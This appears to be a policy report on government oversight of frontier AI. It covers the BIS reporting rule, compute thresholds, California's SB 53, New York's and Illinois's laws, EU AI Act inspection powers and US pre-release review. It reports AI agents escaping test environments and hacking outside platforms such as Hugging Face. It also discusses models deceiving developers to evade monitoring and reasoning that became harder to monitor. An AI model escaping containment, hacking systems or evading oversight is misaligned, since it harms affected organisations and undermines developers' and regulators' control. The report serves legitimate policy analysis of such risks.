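Companies reported under a temporary arrangement. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. By September, Commerce had initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the quarterly reports never began.

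The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how complete the answers were or whether anyone in government acted on them. The survey proves that the US government could obtain this kind of information within about three months of deciding to ask for it, but it is no evidence that the information made anyone safer.

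### Burden and legal authority

BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) thought the 5,000-hour estimate was too low. Winter and Bullock's description of an abandoned rule under which a few companies send an occasional email fits only the first step of this process. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) suggested reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. Annual reports would have reduced paperwork somewhat, but a company could have planned, trained and begun using a model between two reports.

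Safety organisations mostly supported the proposal and wanted it to go further. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) welcomed the "critical visibility" the rule would give the government. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked for a confidential channel for employees and a register of large collections of chips (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). Both would have given BIS information that didn't come from a company's management.

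The legal basis was more controversial. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information to study whether American industry can supply the country's defence. BIS therefore gave a military reason for every question. For example, it said it needed test results to know whether the armed forces could rely on a model and whether an adversary could use one to develop weapons. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, much of the motive for the order came instead from worries about discrimination and lost jobs. Republicans and the industry saw Biden's use of the act as overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

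This objection is weaker against the reporting duties than against the order as a whole, since biological weapons, cyberattacks and stolen weights are plainly matters of defence. A better objection is that the reporting would have been permanent. Winston & Strawn noted that companies previously had to answer only when BIS sent them a survey, whereas the new rule would have made reporting automatic. The act's reference to "industry studies" supports an occasional survey more clearly than indefinite quarterly reports. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule, but its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly.

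Congress did not do so, and on 20 January 2025 Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. This left the proposed rule without the order it was meant to carry out, and BIS without instructions to keep surveying companies. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could order another survey.

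In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the new administration that companies voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, review their models. In return, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, the government could shield them from state rules on the security of frontier models. Anthropic told the administration that a common disclosure standard would make it easier for the federal government to get the information it needed, according to Government Technology. OpenAI's proposal would have let officials examine the models themselves, which the BIS rule did not, but companies could have declined to take part.

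### Calculating training computation

Compute thresholds outlived the order. The European Union uses a lower one, 10^25 operations, and several American laws and bills use 10^26. For a language model, a standard estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. To process one token, the model does two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for nearly every parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The three models in this table are invented.

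| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Small differences in counting can decide whether the law applies. BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would get 6 × 10^25 for the largest model and conclude it had nothing to report. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion per token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the American threshold.

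### Why use a threshold that misses dangerous models?

Lawmakers want to regulate dangerous capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. A law that applied only to dangerous models would require someone to assess the danger before knowing whether the law applied. Because computation is expensive, developers plan it carefully and can tell in advance whether a run will cross a computation threshold. The expense also means that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Anderljung and colleagues list similar advantages, but they present a threshold as only one of several options, none fully satisfying, and expect any definition to cover some harmless models.

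The more serious problem is that a threshold leaves out some dangerous models. As training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved annually, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. A fixed threshold would then miss the models it was designed to catch. A model below the threshold can also gain ability by computing for longer when it answers.

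Developers can also add abilities after the main run. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding success on practice tasks. Biden's order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would seem to include this one, with its total of 1.2 × 10^26. The proposed rule covered any *run* above that amount. Although BIS defined training broadly enough to include later stages, the company could have argued that these were two runs, each below the limit. The change of wording may have been accidental, but it made splitting a run more attractive.

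When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can do the later training. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some minimal requirements for releasing models that are a factor of ten or a hundred below the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) asked BIS to adjust the rule for open-source models, whose original developers may not know what others do with them. It also cited the computer scientist Sara Hooker on the limits of compute thresholds. Hooker had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation* a year earlier, though the paper says contributors need not agree with all of it.

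Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first screen. Under the BIS rule, a developer that crossed it would have had to send a notice and answer questions, and officials would then have used test results to decide which models were worrying. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have spent some staff time on reporting, but officials would not have been told about a dangerous model below it. This is a good reason to set a reporting threshold low, even if a threshold for restrictions should be higher.

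Biden's order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, and BIS revised the definition of a cluster but kept the 10^26 threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as new models did better on standard tests, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Automatic changes would help if an agency was slow or short of experts. They would not have saved the 2023 threshold, which depended on an order that the next president could revoke on his first day.

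## State disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

After Biden's order ended, three states wrote the next American rules for frontier AI, starting with California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a narrower one by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025. The new law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned. Companies write their own safety rules and disclose how they apply them, and the state is supposed to check.

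### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 uses the same threshold as the proposed federal rule, 10^26 operations. The law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more computation than that. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into separate runs. The wording of the proposed federal rule might have allowed this.

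Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and would only have to issue a short report at release, report incidents, be truthful in any statements about catastrophic risk, and protect certain employees.

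A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

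### What companies publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the danger levels it tests for, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

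Any frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a report by the day of release that includes details such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't specify who may ask to see it.

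Release means making the model available to third parties for purposes other than development or evaluation. A model kept for internal use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would therefore not need a public report.

### What companies report in confidence

California relies on confidential summaries to oversee models that companies use internally. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company sets. A company cannot easily avoid making these assessments, because its framework must describe how it assesses internal risks and it must follow that framework. But the company writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no express right to demand the underlying assessment. On the standard schedule, a finding made the day after a summary is sent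 would take about three months to reach the state.

California also gets no advance notice of training runs, which the abandoned federal rule would have required. Officials may first learn of a new model from an internal-use summary or the release report.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, counted from its discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of that office. Four kinds of event count:

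- someone gains access to the model weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

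The first three categories require harm. If a foreign state copied the weights and used them quietly, the company would not have to report it. Nor would it have to report a model that escaped its control but had not yet hurt anyone, unless the model had used deception serious enough for the fourth category. For someone worried about extinction, the fourth category is the most valuable part of the law, since it could produce a warning before a disaster. But the company initially decides whether the risk has materially increased, and it has reasons to say no if it has just discovered an embarrassing failure.

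Even a report filed on time may contain little information. The state's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

### Employees and penalties

Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

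However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow definition to late amendments. "Illusion" is a little strong, because other employees in California keep their general right to report violations of the law. The main gap is in protection for reporting dangers that break no law. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties lacks SB 53's special protection for reporting such a danger. Winter and Bullock wanted that protection for AI company employees generally.

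The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just big enough to count as a large developer, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have duties under this part of the law but face no fine for neglecting them, because the penalty clause covers only large developers. SB 53 also does not let any official enter a company, test a model or stop its development.

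### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found the New York and California laws overwhelmingly similar, with minor but meaningful differences. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws.

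| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Companies above both thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | Nearly the same as California |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
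| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Compulsory audit | None | None | Every year, by an independent third party |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* details what New York's law covers, and Fox News (2026) gives the law's start date. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* sets out Illinois's reporting deadlines. The framework duty takes effect later, at the same time as the audit requirement (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

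From 2027, a company operating in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline for any incident that all three laws cover. California may still receive its report twelve days after the other two states.

The main addition in Illinois is the audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must be independent and experienced, have access to all necessary materials, and respect the company's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The company then publishes a redacted version of the audit report. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

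The audit checks whether a company complies with the law, which includes following its own framework. It could catch a company that promised to test its models for hacking skill before each release and skipped the test, but a company that promised very little could pass.

### The first year

California has not yet had to publish any figures on SB 53's first year, and the reports submitted to the state under the law are exempt from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce a similar one covering reports from employees. Until these are published, outsiders cannot tell how many reports the office has received.

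SB 53's preamble acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law, though not all of them reported consistently enough. As of 2026, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own promises. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market research organisation, approves of this change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends compulsory transparency as the starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

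California's incident-reporting requirement did not apply in its first prominent test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials concluded that the event did not meet SB 53's threshold for a 15-day report, which is meant to bring such events to the state's attention, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. OpenAI did disclose the events to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

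LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require companies to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence companies must keep. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to "review" the reports. The law's five-year retention rule applies to redacted parts of published documents, so a company could discard the records of what a model did during an incident without breaking that rule. A few months later, an investigator might have only the short and plain statement in the company's report.

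The office has begun to add specialists, including Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53. But its workload may grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. All of their developers will have to report incidents, including those with revenue of $500 million or less. The Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions. It could propose a higher threshold, or a lower one to cover capable models trained with less computation.

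*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says these early administrative choices will shape the system for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort urgent incidents from trivial ones. It recommends that California strengthen its network of evaluators, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. The report discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, both of which the law regulates.

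Eight days later, the state government published recommendations that went much further. Under these, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. The legislature would have to act on these recommendations. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers introduced bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight in December, on the first day of the new session. A draft federal law could override some of these bills.

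### Companies that write their own rules

Critics of SB 53 object most often that companies choose the standards by which the state judges them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom's assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough." It adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

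The penalties may make developers' frameworks vaguer. Since the state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, a lawyer would advise the company to promise only what it is sure to do and to phrase the rest vaguely. The duty to publish and justify changes somewhat discourages companies from weakening existing promises, but it doesn't fix promises that were vague from the start.

Defenders reply that disclosure produces the evidence for better rules later. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment while giving the state the data it needs as risks emerge. Like Winter and Bullock, Singer and colleagues favor learning before regulating, and for much the same reason. They add that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and asks them to disclose the evidence.

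The first year only partly supports this reply. Fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, his government recommended stricter rules, citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But the best known of those incidents fell outside SB 53's definition, and the state seems to have learned at least as much from voluntary disclosures and outside investigators as from the channels it had created. A simple remedy would be to widen the definition to include theft of weights and loss of control whether or not anyone was hurt, so that the state would also receive reports of near misses it could learn from.

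### Secret material in state offices

A second objection is that states are the wrong place to send the most sensitive information. Understanding a test result on biological weapons may require classified knowledge that state emergency officials usually don't have. Spies would also have more targets, because from 2027 confidential reports on frontier models could go to four offices in three states.

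SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. Before passing an incident report to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or another state agency, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security. These rules keep documents away from the public, but they don't secure the office's computers against a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 makes it easy for a company that doubts the state's security to protect itself by writing a less detailed summary.

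*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. States would not each have to build their own system, and New York might be able to share what it learned with other states within 72 hours. But the platform would also put many companies' secrets in one place.

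Better security would not give the states more expertise, but defenders of state laws can reasonably answer that the states can use outside auditors. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. An auditor could examine secret material inside the company and send the state only its conclusions. Even with these two laws, SB 53 itself requires no audit.

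### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts has considered going further than California and Illinois, in section 106 of an economic development bill. The provision would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Illinois will instead have auditors check a company's compliance once a year. An amendment by Senator Rush, in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would also require large developers to publish a risk report with an overall assessment of catastrophic risks.

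Anthropic supports the independent tests in the Massachusetts bill, while Google and OpenAI oppose them. Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, relays their objections from a report in The Information. OpenAI wrote to the legislature in August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois, and later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so a company could not be sure what its results meant or whether it had complied. Two industry associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), had opposed the whole section of the bill in July, partly because it would regulate digital services across state lines.

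Google's objection has some merit. An auditor in Illinois can compare a company's conduct with a written framework, but two evaluators who test the same model for catastrophic risk may use different methods and reach different conclusions. But standards are unlikely to develop until someone has to run the tests, and officials would at least learn from differing results how uncertain the assessments are.

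In early September, a conference committee of the two chambers had yet to decide whether to keep the provision. It does not appear to have become law since. AEI in October and Singer and colleagues in November named only California, New York and Illinois as states with such laws.

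## The European Union's reporting duties and inspection powers

The three state laws rely mostly on companies' own reports. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, also starts with company reports, but it lets officials check them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission and its AI Office have had the power to demand documents, test a model and have it withdrawn from the European market.

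### Models with systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". These are models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

In the European Commission's current text, *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The company may argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. These provisions make the European threshold less rigid than the American ones.

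Companies can give such early notice because they allocate computing power before training, according to *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The notice period starts when the company knows that a model will require notice, so the Commission avoids the waits of up to three months that were possible under the abandoned US rule's quarterly schedule.

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

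### The Code of Practice

These duties are short and vague, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that spells them out. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

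The safety and security chapter asks for four main things:

- a safety framework, which a new signatory must adopt within four weeks of its notice to the Commission, and which the AI Office must receive unredacted within five business days;
- a model report by the day of release, with the test results, the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
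- reports of serious incidents;
- a security goal that names the attackers the company means to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing.

The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
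| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years, which the state laws do not clearly require.

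The Code's five-day deadline, unlike California's law, covers stolen weights even if nobody is hurt. But the Act's definition of a serious incident lists kinds of harm and doesn't mention theft, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it has nothing to report until the theft causes one of those harms.

### One model from plan to incident

The table follows a hypothetical American company that has signed the Code and is about to train its first model above the threshold, which it intends to sell in Europe. The company sets aside the computing power on 1 March 2027. Training lasts from April to early July, employees start using the model on 12 July, and customers get it on 20 September. The table assumes that the company uses all the time allowed.

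| Event | Date | AI Office learns by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commits to the training run | 1 March | 15 March | 2 weeks |
| Company adopts its safety framework | 12 April | 19 April | 1 week |
| A test during training shows a jump in hacking skill | 10 May | 20 September | 19 weeks |
| Employees begin using the model | 12 July | 20 September | 10 weeks |
| Thieves copy the weights; the company notices on 8 November | 1 November | 13 November | 12 days |

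If the Office agrees that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full model report up to 15 business days after release (11 October in this case), with an interim version in the meantime.

The Office would learn of the run before it started and of the theft within two weeks. It would wait longest for the hacking result, which a government worried about catastrophe would most want to know. Under the Code, companies are to run lighter tests at set points during development, but they do not have to send in the results as they arrive. An alert official who received the notice in March could ask for the results in May, though it is disputable whether the company would have to answer before release.

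### What the AI Office can do

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires a company to keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. The Commission sets a deadline in each request.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the company's answers are insufficient or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its programming interface, source code or other technical means. This power to evaluate models is the main difference from SB 53, which gives officials no testing powers.

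Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding commitments instead.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a violation. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

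None of these articles lets the Office issue an emergency order over training. The strongest step it can take is to remove a model from the European market, which would protect European customers from a faulty product. That would do much less about a model that had escaped its developer's control in California, because the company could keep running the model there.

### The first four months

The powers took effect amid security incidents involving AI companies' own models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during tests, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Both companies told EU officials what had happened, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

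The Commission's first reported use of the new powers came in early September, when it asked selected developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the developers, but said some others received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described it as questioning both companies. No Article 92 evaluation, corrective measure or fine has become public.

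It is too early to call this weak enforcement, since four months is a short time for an investigation. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complaining that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Experience before August suggests that the EU needed the power to compel. The Next Web reported that the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

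The Office is also small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the Parliament it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them technically trained. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. McNeil reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor companies, but in late September the New York Times still found only about 40 in the safety unit, so the new posts do not seem to have doubled it. Recruitment had been slow from the start. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the top companies can easily earn seven figures.

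### Who defines safe?

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that more staff and access would not fix a deeper problem. The Code lists the stages at which a company must disclose information, but the company largely decides what is relevant and how to describe it. The Office therefore enforces definitions that it did not write and cannot easily compare between companies.

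Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task in a test of dangerous skills, nobody could tell whether it was able to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes at the task, which is the cautious choice because it risks overstating the danger instead of missing it. But this is a judgment about which error is worse, and another company could decide the opposite and report a reassuringly low score. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment, meaning its trained tendency to behave as intended. Test results could not have settled whether that was acceptable.

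The criticism applies less to the choice of risks, because the Code requires every signatory to assess the same four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also usually requires independent outside evaluators, and the Office can run its own tests if it doubts the company's. But companies still make the most important decision, which is the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

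Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set fixed standards, because the technology changes too fast. Lena instead proposes a public list, owned by the Office, of the points at which developers make judgment calls. Each company would record its decision and reasons at each point, so officials could see which companies were consistent outliers. The list would cost little and could start with documents that are already public. Officials would still have to decide what to do about an outlier, and a company could still defend a lax choice at length.

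### Models that never reach the European market

The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act's definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. An internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2 may therefore fall outside the law, however capable it is.

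The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known incident of 2026, exposed the same weakness. The New York Times investigation, which Uuk summarises in the October newsletter, found that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The breach also did too little harm to meet California's definition of a reportable event.

Righini points out that a US address doesn't put a company beyond the regulator's reach, and a foreign developer that sells in Europe must appoint a representative there. The Act also gives reasons to read the exemption narrowly. The duty to give notice can begin before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. Recital 97 exempts internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that relies on an internal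 model to build the products it sells might fail that test. The Code's model report must also describe how the model has been used to develop other models, so some information about internal work would be disclosed with the next release.

These arguments are reasonable, but no court has ruled on them, and they are strongest for models that eventually reach customers. A company could also respond to stricter enforcement by selling its newest model everywhere except Europe. The EU would then lose access to the model and much of its claim to information about it.

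Political pressure may limit the EU's oversight more than the law does. After Brussels fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen has said the EU will keep enforcing its rules, but if the Commission fears a trade dispute, it may prefer a long dialogue to a fine.

### Hungary's proposal

In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team, which would directly address the delay before release. The team's EU experts would join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December, as Bede (2026) reported in *Tanács Zoltán*.

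In the imagined case, such a team could have learned of the hacking result on 10 May, 19 weeks earlier than under the Code. It would also have had the power to stop development, which Article 93 does not give the AI Office.

Public responses have been few. Martino Lena agrees that access is necessary but thinks it is not enough, because a team inside a company would still grade the model by the company's own criteria. Tanács notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made similar suggestions in a recent essay, including a role for independent outside experts in development and testing. The similarity is limited, because a company can choose its outside experts and end a voluntary arrangement. Tanács argues that governments therefore have to take over these ideas, and that European countries would achieve much more together than separately.

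During negotiations over a revision of the Act, national governments proposed a draft that would have given the Office's inspectors access to the "premises, documents, employees and data" of AI operators, Agence Europe reported. But most of the relevant premises are in the United States, where EU officials cannot enter them without permission. The EU could make hosting a team of experts a condition of selling in Europe, but this would work only on companies that value the European market more than their privacy. The EU would also need far more staff, because placing five experts in each of eight companies would occupy the whole of the present safety unit.

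## US government review of models before release in 2026

On 12 June 2026, seven weeks before the EU's powers to enforce its AI Act took effect, the US government sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to take its two newest models offline. The United States had no counterpart to the AI Act. The government relied instead on a ten-day-old executive order inviting companies to a voluntary review, an export-control law written for other technologies, and companies' desire to stay on good terms with the White House.

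### Mythos and the change of policy

President Donald Trump returned to office promising to free the AI industry from government constraints. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, Mythos was the first model to cause panic in Washington, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. Within weeks, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to vet new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first, without the power to block it. The companies cooperated, partly to avoid harsher measures.

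Two months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around that label and use Anthropic's new models.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft order in May that put new models through several layers of government review, first to decide which ones qualified and then to assess them. The final version left one official to decide which models qualified.

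### What the order says

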